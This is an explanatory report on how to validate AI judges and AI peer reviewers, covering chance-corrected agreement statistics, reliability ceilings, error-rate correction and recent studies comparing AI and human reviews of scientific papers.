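When judging the fractions proposal, the referees and the machine might also both give higher marks to confident prose. They would then agree closely about which arguments are strong, but both would be measuring confidence. The funder could test for this by rewriting an argument in plainer language and checking whether its score falls.

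A valid judge can still be inaccurate. Suppose a judge's scores measure only the strength of an argument and are right on average, but vary by two points either way. A funder who rejects everything below 6 will sometimes reject an argument that deserves a 7. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation, but not a bias toward confident prose.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of items on which they give the same verdict:

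percent agreement = items with the same verdict ÷ all items

Two raters can agree often even if neither is judging the items. If nearly all the items are fine, raters who approve everything without reading it will agree with each other and nearly always be right, but they will never catch a bad item.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), two scientists independently marked each of 908 criticisms of journal papers as correct or incorrect. The published counts imply that both scientists called 743 criticisms correct, both called 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 129. Percent agreement is therefore 779 ÷ 908, or 85.8%.

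Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. To calculate chance agreement, we assume that each scientist gives verdicts at random but calls criticisms correct at the usual rate, which was about 89%. Two random verdicts would then both be "correct" 0.89 × 0.89 of the time and both be "incorrect" 0.11 × 0.11 of the time, for a total of about 0.80, or 0.803 without rounding. The observed agreement was 0.858, so kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) ÷ (1 − 0.803), or 0.28.

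Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess only on items they find hard, and that there are few of these when the verdicts are lopsided. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.20. AC1 is then (0.858 − 0.197) ÷ (1 − 0.197), or 0.82. On a conventional scale, agreement across the same 908 pairs of verdicts is "fair" by kappa (0.28) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.82).

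The three figures measure different things. The 85.8% estimates how often a second scientist would give the same verdict on criticisms like these. Kappa is more useful for finding out whether scientists pick out the same bad criticisms. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. Random verdicts would have produced 11%, and kappa is the increase from 11% to 36% as a fraction of the increase from 11% to 100%. AC1 estimates how much of the possible agreement the scientists reached after excluding lucky guesses on hard items, so its accuracy depends on its assumption about guessing.

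Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because kappa can be low when one verdict is rare, even if the raters are accurate. Two scientists who each judge 92% of criticisms correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree about 85% of the time. Their kappa is 0.71 if half of the criticisms are incorrect, but only 0.31 if 5% are, although their accuracy is the same in both cases. So the low kappa in the real data doesn't show that the scientists were careless.

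But the low kappa is still informative. In the imaginary case with few incorrect criticisms, more than 60% of the "incorrect" verdicts are mistakes, because even careful raters produce more false alarms than there are real faults. AC1 does not reflect this. Two people who called 89% of the criticisms correct at random, without reading them, would get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.75, so an AC1 of 0.82 is less impressive than its label suggests.

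AC1 also doesn't show how much agreement differed between human and AI criticisms. It was 0.81 for the human criticisms and 0.84 for the AI ones, while kappa was 0.12 and 0.47. The underlying counts imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the time for human criticisms and about 54% for AI criticisms. Anyone who uses such verdicts as ground truth for catching bad criticisms needs to know these rates, which neither AC1 nor percent agreement shows.

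### The ceiling that noisy ratings impose

When human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge will not match them perfectly. Classical test theory, the standard model in educational measurement, treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores, and researchers can estimate it from the correlation between two independent sets of ratings. A perfect judge would return the true scores, so its correlation with the ratings would be

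highest possible correlation = √reliability.

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.72, the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach with them is about 0.85. This ceiling is higher than 0.72 because reliability is the correlation between two sets of ratings that both contain errors, whereas a perfect judge makes none. A judge that correlates at 0.80 with such ratings has little room to improve. Dividing 0.80 by 0.85 gives 0.94, an estimate of the judge's correlation with the true scores.

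Averaging several raters' judgements cancels some of their error and raises the ceiling on a judge's measured agreement with them, which can make a machine judge look better than it is. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a machine judge with 16 human experts. Pairs of experts' rankings correlated at 0.158 on average, while the judge's rankings correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average. The paper uses 0.158 as the benchmark. But the average of 16 experts has much less random error than one expert's ranking, so an expert's ranking would also correlate better with it.

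The classical model gives a rough idea of how much better. If two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For 16 experts this is 0.75, and the ceiling is about 0.87. By the same reasoning, one expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still comes out well ahead, but the figure to compare with its 0.715 is about 0.34. (Even that is shaky, because the judge and the experts gave nearly everything top marks and so left little to rank.)

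The calculation of the ceiling assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters are impressed by confident prose, their shared taste becomes part of the estimated true score. The nine people in Tiwari's experiment agreed so closely that the ceiling was almost 1, but that only means another nine people like them would give nearly the same scores. A judge can reach a high ceiling by repeating the raters' mistakes, and will fall short of it if it doesn't share their taste.

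"Human ceiling" also sometimes means how well one person agrees with the others, as it does in Yang and colleagues' paper. Their best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 on one dataset, where the human figure was 0.920, and 0.620 on another, where the human figure was 0.562. A judge can easily beat a typical person if people's judgements are noisy enough, though it can't be expected to beat a true ceiling.

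### A fair comparison with people

The fair way to compare a machine judge with a person is to measure both against the same target. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this for three tests of machine judges in software engineering. They removed each human rater from the panel in turn, compared that rater's scores with the median of the rest, and used the result as the standard for the machine. The best judges from the original studies all fell below that standard overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

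Some researchers had noticed that machine judges seem to beat people on the items people dispute most. He et al. found that much of this apparent advantage can come from how researchers choose the items. Suppose we collect the code summaries on which three raters disagreed. Some are hard to rate, while on others a rater made a mistake. Because we chose the summaries for these raters' disagreement, the raters are bound to agree badly on them. The machine's mistakes played no part in the choice, so it looks better than the raters by comparison.

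To test this, they treated one human rater as if he were the machine judge. They used disagreement among the other raters to identify the contested summaries, then scored him as they would a machine. He showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo in judging whether a summary covered the code's content. The model may still have had a real advantage, but the contested summaries were not evidence of one.

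Even in a fair comparison, a judge's agreement with people doesn't establish how often it is right. Suppose a panel's yes-or-no verdicts are right 90% of the time, and a machine agrees with 85% of them. The machine could then be right anywhere from 75% to 95% of the time. It is right 95% of the time if it disagrees wherever the panel is wrong, and 75% of the time if it copies all the panel's mistakes and disagrees only where the panel is right.

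If both referees of the fractions proposal overlook the missing factor of two in the sample size, a machine that also overlooks it will match them perfectly, and a machine that finds it will lose a point for disagreeing. Anyone can settle that case with a calculator. But when the objection is that the argument is weak, the funder may have only the referees' opinions to go on, so a machine that judges the argument better than they do will look mistaken.

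### Correcting for a known error rate

If we know how often a judge errs, we can correct the totals we calculate from its verdicts. Kim and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and measure how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same objection. They first tested the model on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 pairs that didn't match (a specificity of 96.8%).

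Where both criticisms came from human reviewers, the model called 6% of the pairs matches. Some of these were false alarms, and the model also missed some real matches. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for both:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is 0.060 + 0.968 − 1, or 0.028, and the denominator is 0.871 + 0.968 − 1, or 0.839. The corrected rate is therefore about 3.3%, little more than half the apparent rate, which includes false alarms. Among 1,000 pairs with 33 real matches, the model finds about 29 of the matches and wrongly flags about 31 of the other 967 pairs, for a total of 60, or 6%.

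The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. About half of the 60 pairs are still mistakes, and we can't use the formula to identify them. The correction is also sensitive to small errors when the thing we are counting is rare. The specificity was estimated from three false alarms among 94 pairs. With one false alarm, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with six it would have been zero. Kim and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7.7%.

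The formula also assumes that the judge errs as often on the new pairs as on the test pairs. None of the 164 test pairs came from two human reviewers, and Kim and colleagues call the assumption plausible but untested. If a funder tested a judge on old proposals that people wrote themselves, then used it on new ones that applicants had polished with AI, the old error rates might no longer hold.

Many people who use machine judges never measure the judges' error rates. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that when they have no trusted scores to compare with, they implicitly account for sampling uncertainty but ignore their uncertainty about the judge. Scoring 10,000 proposals instead of 100 reduces only the sampling uncertainty.

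Measuring a judge's error rates requires a sample of cases with known right answers. Careful readers can supply those answers when the question is whether two criticisms make the same objection, but when the question is whether an argument is weak, they can only offer more opinions. The sensitivity and specificity then describe how well the judge reproduces those opinions, and the corrected rate estimates how often people would call an argument weak.

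### When machine judges agree with one another

When several models agree on a judgement, they may all be detecting the same quality or all making the same mistake. We can't tell which from their agreement alone, so we also need to measure how well they agree with people, even though human ratings are expensive.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models rated each answer on how well it met the checkable requirements of the task ("task quality"), whether its language was acceptable, and whether it contained made-up information. The correlations were as follows.

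| Rubric | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two rubrics that Mukherjee and colleagues call subjective, the models agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. Someone who saw only the agreement between models might have concluded that they could replace the human raters. The models agreed with people much more on task quality. Comparing the models with the average of the three human ratings would have raised that agreement from 0.418 to 0.519 and made them seem to outperform people.

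Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. Under the classical model, we can estimate how well a single model tracks the human raters' shared opinion by dividing its correlation with a person by the ceiling. This gives about 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations, compared with 0.69, 0.60 and 0.60 for a single person.

The same models judged the same answers on every rubric, so this comparison is cleaner than one between different tasks. It suggests that machine judges do better where people can check the answer, but only one rubric was checkable. Calling hallucinations subjective is also a little odd, since one can look up whether an answer made something up. Perhaps the raters had to rely on what they already knew.

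Adding votes helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors in any two votes have correlation c, k votes are worth only about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent ones. Yang and colleagues measured this correlation by running the same judge several times. It was about 0.95 for one family of models, which makes five votes worth barely more than one. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the family, went from 46.3% accuracy with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

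Mukherjee and colleagues tested panels of up to five different models and extrapolated to a panel of unlimited size. They measure the match between the panel and the average of two people as an angle, which we converted to a correlation. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation rises from about 0.25 with one model to 0.40 with an unlimited panel, compared with 0.43 for a single person. For hallucinations, it rises from 0.29 to 0.43, compared with 0.44 for a person. They conclude that no panel of these models would reach the human level on either rubric. The shortfall is small enough that a funder who could afford only one referee might reasonably accept it, but one who could afford several would do better with people, because averaging improves a human panel too.

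Other studies have also found, to different degrees, that models agree with one another more than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, pairs of models correlated at 0.83, pairs of people at 0.71, and a model and a person at about 0.65. Here, though, a model matched a person almost as well as another person did. *M-GATE* calls the models' average score a reliable stand-in for human consensus because averaging cancels individual noise. The correlation between models and people supports that conclusion better than the correlation between models does, because averaging can't cancel an error that all the models make.

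Using a different kind of machine may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training, a reluctance to give top marks, conventions that the rubric doesn't mention, and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. If the human raters followed an unwritten convention, all the machines could apply the rubric correctly and still be marked wrong on the same items.

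### When several ratings are defensible

So far we have assumed that each item has one right rating, even if people can't see it clearly. But a careful rater may think that more than one rating is defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks force raters to choose one option, so they don't record whether a rater would have accepted another.

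Suppose 100 referees have to say whether the argument in the fractions proposal is weak. Forty think that "yes" is the only defensible answer, and sixty think that "yes" and "no" are both defensible. When they have to choose, the sixty give the author the benefit of the doubt and say "no", so the tally is 40 to 60. Now compare two machine judges, each of which we run 100 times:

- Judge A has exactly the same opinions as the referees. In 40 runs it accepts only "yes", and in 60 it accepts both. But when it has to choose, it resolves doubt by saying "yes", so its tally is 100 to 0.
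- Judge B accepts only "yes" in 40 runs and only "no" in the other 60. Its tally is 40 to 60.

Judge A agrees with the referees about everything except what to do when in doubt, yet by the tallies it matches them very poorly. Judge B matches them perfectly by the tallies, though it usually rules out an answer that all of them would accept. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that when some raters would accept several answers, infinitely many patterns of opinion are consistent with the same tally.

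Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They used each measure of agreement to choose the best judge, then checked how well that judge did in practical work such as filtering out bad answers. The usual measures sometimes picked a judge that performed 31% worse than the one the researchers' own method picked. The models also differed greatly in how they handled doubt. When they judged whether a summary was fluent, the estimated probability that a model would accept the favourable answer after choosing the unfavourable one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

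The 31% is a worst case and depends partly on assumptions. The datasets contained only the human raters' forced choices, not which other answers they would have accepted, so the researchers had to try a range of possibilities. The experiments therefore show that forced choices can badly mislead someone choosing a judge, but not how often this happens.

The best remedy is to tell raters what to do when they are in doubt, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they consider defensible, and the researcher can compare these sets instead of single choices. This is more work for the raters, but they needn't do it for every item. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. Where only forced choices exist, comparing the full distribution of human ratings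 with the judge's is usually better than reducing the human ratings to a majority verdict. The method covers only ratings with a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to a score out of 100.

Sets of defensible answers also help separate doubt from disagreement. If fifty referees say "yes" and fifty say "no", they may all think the case could go either way, in which case the funder can accept either verdict from a machine. Or they may be two camps that each consider the other mistaken. Either verdict would then contradict one camp, so the funder has to decide whose standard the machine should apply.

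## Whether criticisms of a scientific paper are correct and important

Many criticisms of scientific papers, like the one about the control group in the fractions proposal, need an expert to check them. Journals' and conferences' decisions to accept or reject papers are too unreliable to use as ground truth for testing a machine reviewer, and they don't show whether any particular criticism is right.

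### Why accept-or-reject verdicts are a poor standard

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently it reviews papers. In 2014 it sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, describe this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021 with 882 papers. In both years, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021.

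In 2021 the two committees agreed on 77.0% of the papers. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rate would have agreed on 64.9%, so the committees' verdicts were not purely random. But a machine that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with the committees 77.3% of the time, because they rejected most papers. A high rate of agreement with conference decisions is therefore not evidence of skill.

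Some of the inconsistency came from borderline papers. If we ignore disagreements that a committee's own doubts could explain, the 23.0% falls to 16.0%. But the committees also disagreed about the best papers. One chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Verdicts are also an insensitive measure of changes in review quality. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large conference, which randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help from them. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. The help may have made little difference, but 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey admitted using a model anyway, so the two groups' use of models differed less than intended. Criticisms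 can also improve without changing a yes-or-no verdict.

Even a consistent verdict would leave out most of what an author needs. Two referees could both reject the fractions proposal, one because its control group is confounded and the other because of a fault it doesn't have.

### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms of papers close to their own fields. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human referees. The rest came from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the same version of each manuscript as the referees. The AI reviewers could also open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found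 the real reviews.

The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? They had to answer "not correct" if they had any slight doubt.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? A typo, for example, counts as marginal.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it with enough evidence?

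Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. After rating all the criticisms of a paper, each scientist chose the best and worst human reviews of it, which served as standards for the AI reviewers. The results below are averaged over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
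|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human. The other two did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on that measure, and all three scored higher than the lowest-rated human.

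The machines did worse than the best humans at judging whether a fault exists, but better at judging whether it matters. If judges were more accurate on questions that are easier to check, we might expect the opposite, because it is usually easier to check whether a fault exists than whether it matters.

The lead may be largely due to the instructions, though. The AI reviewers were told to list at most five criticisms, to leave out minor ones, and to expect experts to check their claims. The human referees had no such limit. A referee who lists five serious faults and ten typos gets a lower percentage than one who lists only the same five faults. The limit of five therefore seems likely to have raised the AI reviewers' percentages, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them.

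In total, the scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 to criticisms by GPT-5.2. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, and those of the other two models in just over 30%.

The scientists chose the best human review after rating its criticisms, so a referee who happened to get generous ratings was more likely to be chosen. This probably inflates the 92.3% and makes the machines look less correct by comparison. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, because their criticisms had a distinctive layout with labelled claims and quotations, so any prejudice for or against machines could have affected the ratings.

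### Is correctness easier to check than importance?

The scientists agreed about correctness on 85.8% of the 908 criticisms that two of them rated. They agreed about significance on only 59.9% of the 743 criticisms that both raters considered correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that significance is the most subjective of the three questions.

Whether a criticism is correct is plausibly easier to verify than whether it is significant. A scientist can check whether a paper lacks a control group, but the importance of the omission depends on what the paper is meant to show and on the standards of its field. However, the two agreement percentages can't be compared directly. Correctness had two options and significance had three, so people choosing at random would agree half the time about correctness and a third of the time about significance. Most criticisms were also correct, which makes agreement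 about correctness even more likely.

Correcting for chance doesn't settle whether agreement is lower on significance than on correctness. Gwet's AC1 falls from 0.82 for correctness to 0.44 for significance, but Cohen's kappa rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. A cleaner test would offer two answer options for each question and include more bad criticisms.

The disagreement matters to authors whatever its cause. For 298 criticisms, about a third of the total, both scientists called the criticism correct but rated its significance differently. Both gave full marks to only 277. An author who asks two experts which criticisms to act on may well get different advice from each.

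### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, and 260 of these described weaknesses of the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 16 types. The five most common were:

- ignoring what is normal in a field (54 comments)
- making demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope (46)
- claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it (37)
- repeating the other AI reviewers' points (28)
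- being vague or long-winded (24).

In one example of the first type, GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN, where the work was done, keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. So a criticism can be true and still be a poor one. An outsider might still think the field's norm is the real problem. The scientist's verdict shows what physicists expect of a paper, which is usually what a journal wants to know, but not whether they should expect more.

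In an example of the third type, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper had, and the scientist gave the line numbers, so anyone could check this in the manuscript. Kim and colleagues blame the way the AI reviewers handled long material. When it no longer fitted in the model's working memory, the system replaced it with a summary, which could lose details.

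The two mistakes call for different remedies. A developer can easily count false claims that something is missing and use the count to improve the system. Finding the mistake about particle physics took someone who knew the field. The model still got the pollution paper wrong, even though that paper was easy to check.

The scientists praised the AI reviewers mainly for work that people tend to skip. Of 132 comments about strengths, 45 were about statistics and methods, and 28 were about reading the authors' code. For instance, GPT-5.2 noticed that a formula in a physics paper didn't match the paper's own algorithm, so readers couldn't tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer of the paper, human or AI, checked this. The scientist found the comment impressive and admitted to rarely reading code when reviewing because it takes too long.

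### How much a second AI reviewer adds

Journals use several referees partly because they notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms and found that both made the same objection in about 3% of pairs from two humans and about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter. Two reviews with four criticisms each give 16 pairs of criticisms to compare, while two with nine each give 81. If three pairs match in each case, the match rate is 19% for the shorter reviews and 4% for the longer ones.

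The share of criticisms that only one panel member makes is a more informative measure of repetition. In panels that Kim and colleagues simulated for 53 papers, three AI reviewers made 12.7 criticisms per paper, of which 3.1 (24%) were unique, while three humans made 25.8, of which 11.5 (45%) were unique. The AI reviewers therefore repeated one another more than the humans did, but not six or seven times as much.

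A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human referee's criticisms, close to the 26% that another human raised. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones no human had raised, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of a paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same objection in only 46% of cases.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Fully positive and unique |
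|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 1.8 |

Kim and colleagues use these figures to recommend a panel of two humans and one AI. But the last column understates the value of an all-AI panel because it leaves out every criticism that two reviewers share. An author still learns about a serious fault when all three models point it out. The three AI reviewers made about 7.5 fully positive criticisms per paper, most of which were left out because they were shared. The three humans made about 11.2, so they gave the author more useful criticisms, but also more to read.

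### Can a machine do the scientists' job?

To avoid repeating a 469-hour study for every new model, Kim and colleagues tested whether language models could rate the criticisms instead. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at judging correctness. It agreed with one scientist 87.9% of the time and with the other 85.3%, about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a rater who called every criticism correct would have agreed with the scientists 88.9% of the time on average. A more useful test is whether the machine can pick out the incorrect criticisms. Kim and colleagues report these results for GPT-5.4, which rejected 23 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had called incorrect and 41 of the 743 that both had called correct. So it had some skill, but most of these 64 rejected criticisms were sound.

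Many of these errors occurred because GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that partly answered a criticism and then dismissed the criticism altogether. For example, one referee asked the authors to report sample sizes consistently, and GPT-5.4 replied that they usually did report them.

Kim and colleagues also suspect that GPT-5.4 was too lenient towards AI reviewers, because they wrote 10 of the 13 bad criticisms it accepted. This is weak evidence of leniency, since the paper's agreement figures imply that AI reviewers wrote about 25 of the 36 bad criticisms overall. An unbiased rater that accepted 13 of the 36 would be expected to accept about nine from AI reviewers.

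They then used a machine rater to build PeerReview Bench, which tests new AI reviewers on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the machine rater rates as fully positive. Recall is the share of the humans' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
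|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |

In each family the newer model had the lower F1, but it didn't necessarily review papers worse. Human referees had made an average of ten fully positive criticisms per paper, and the AI reviewers could make only five, so most of the AI reviewers couldn't achieve high recall. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its precision didn't fall.

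For some models, the precision figures are also much higher than the scientists' ratings. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the machine rater's figure is 88.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures are 53.1% and 75.5%, but for Gemini 3.0 Pro they are nearly equal, at 50.2% and 53.4%. The AI reviewers wrote new reviews for the benchmark, which may explain a little of the gaps. Even so, GPT-5.4's 93.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of its criticisms that scientists would endorse.

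### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI-26 conference tested an AI reviewer on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. It used GPT-5 in stages, five of which examined the paper's story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

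The organisers tried the system before the conference on papers written to test whether it could find mathematical or logical errors, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). Biswas and colleagues later built a larger test of this kind. They had one language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers, one error at a time, and another check whether each review found the error. The full system found 64% of the errors, and a single prompt to the same model found 43%.

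To see whether the planted errors were worth finding, two people inspected 35 of them.

| Type of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Errors that both people thought a review should mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
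| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The system found errors of correctness most often and errors of significance least often. This may be because machines do better where checking is easier, but the planted errors of significance were also among the least convincing. A good reviewer will leave out a fault that is too minor to mention, and the test will count this as a failure. With only seven examples of each type, we can't tell how much of the difference this explains.

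The researchers knew where the errors were, so the test can measure one part of accuracy, whether the system finds them. It doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would do well by finding most of the planted errors. Biswas and colleagues also didn't give the test to human reviewers, so we can't tell from it whether the system is better than they are.

The pilot's survey of authors, reviewers and conference officials measures approval. It drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to make technical errors of their own. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2%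 did not.

The University of Texas at Austin's notice to participants, *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025), describes the study as a comparison of usefulness and factual accuracy. But the survey asked people whether a review had identified errors accurately, and nobody checked their answers. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were especially favourable to the AI reviews, perhaps because the reviews were good, or perhaps because they didn't recommend rejection.

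Reviewers and conference officials gave more mixed answers. Of them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments about the pilot was that AI reviews misjudged novelty, significance and impact.

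The pilot did check one aspect of the AI reviews' accuracy directly, their citations. The researchers ran 1,356 citations from 100 of the reviews through a tool that detects invented references, then inspected the doubtful ones by hand. All the cited works existed, and the only mistake they found was a wrong venue. Language models were once notorious for inventing references, but this easily checked error had become very rare.

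### A newer comparison

The most recent direct comparison favours machines much more strongly. King and Worthington collected 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to help academics improve their papers before submission. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts twice, once with the same instructions as the humans and no tools, and once with a special prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews without being told who wrote them, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

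This reverses the finding that AI reviewers are wrong more often than good human ones. The newer model is probably part of the reason, but the two studies also measured correctness differently. Kim and colleagues' scientists could catch both a reviewer who overlooked the correction in the air pollution paper and one who asks particle physicists for details they never publish. King and Worthington checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, which would catch the first mistake but could easily miss the second.

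King and Worthington also guarded against a machine judge's possible preference for machine prose by using a judge from a different company and testing the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' verdicts make it less likely that the result came only from one model favoring another's writing.

King and Worthington summarise other recent comparisons, whose results differ. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The models, instructions and fields all differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

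In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) calls King and Worthington's study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help to improve papers, and argues that an accountable editor should still decide what to publish. The first claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision.

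## Research promise tested against later results

A reader can check a criticism of a finished paper against the paper itself. But when a reviewer calls the fractions proposal promising, the work has not been done yet, so a reader can test that judgement only against later results.

### Four meanings of "promising"

The reviewer might mean any of four things:

| Meaning | In the fractions proposal | What would check it | When |
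|---|---|---|---|
| The method will work | The app beats the workbook | The pupils' test results | When the trial ends |
| The finished study will be good | Referees will rate the completed trial highly | Independent reviews of the paper | Some weeks or months later |
| The paper will be cited | Other researchers will refer to it | A citation count | A first impression in a year or two, a fuller one in ten |
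| The work will prove valuable | Some pupils will learn fractions better because of it | Evidence about what schools did, and what they would have done otherwise | Perhaps in decades, perhaps never |

A study can easily do well on one of these results and badly on another, as when a good trial finds no benefit and stops schools from wasting money on the app. A judge could be good at forecasting one result and useless at forecasting another.

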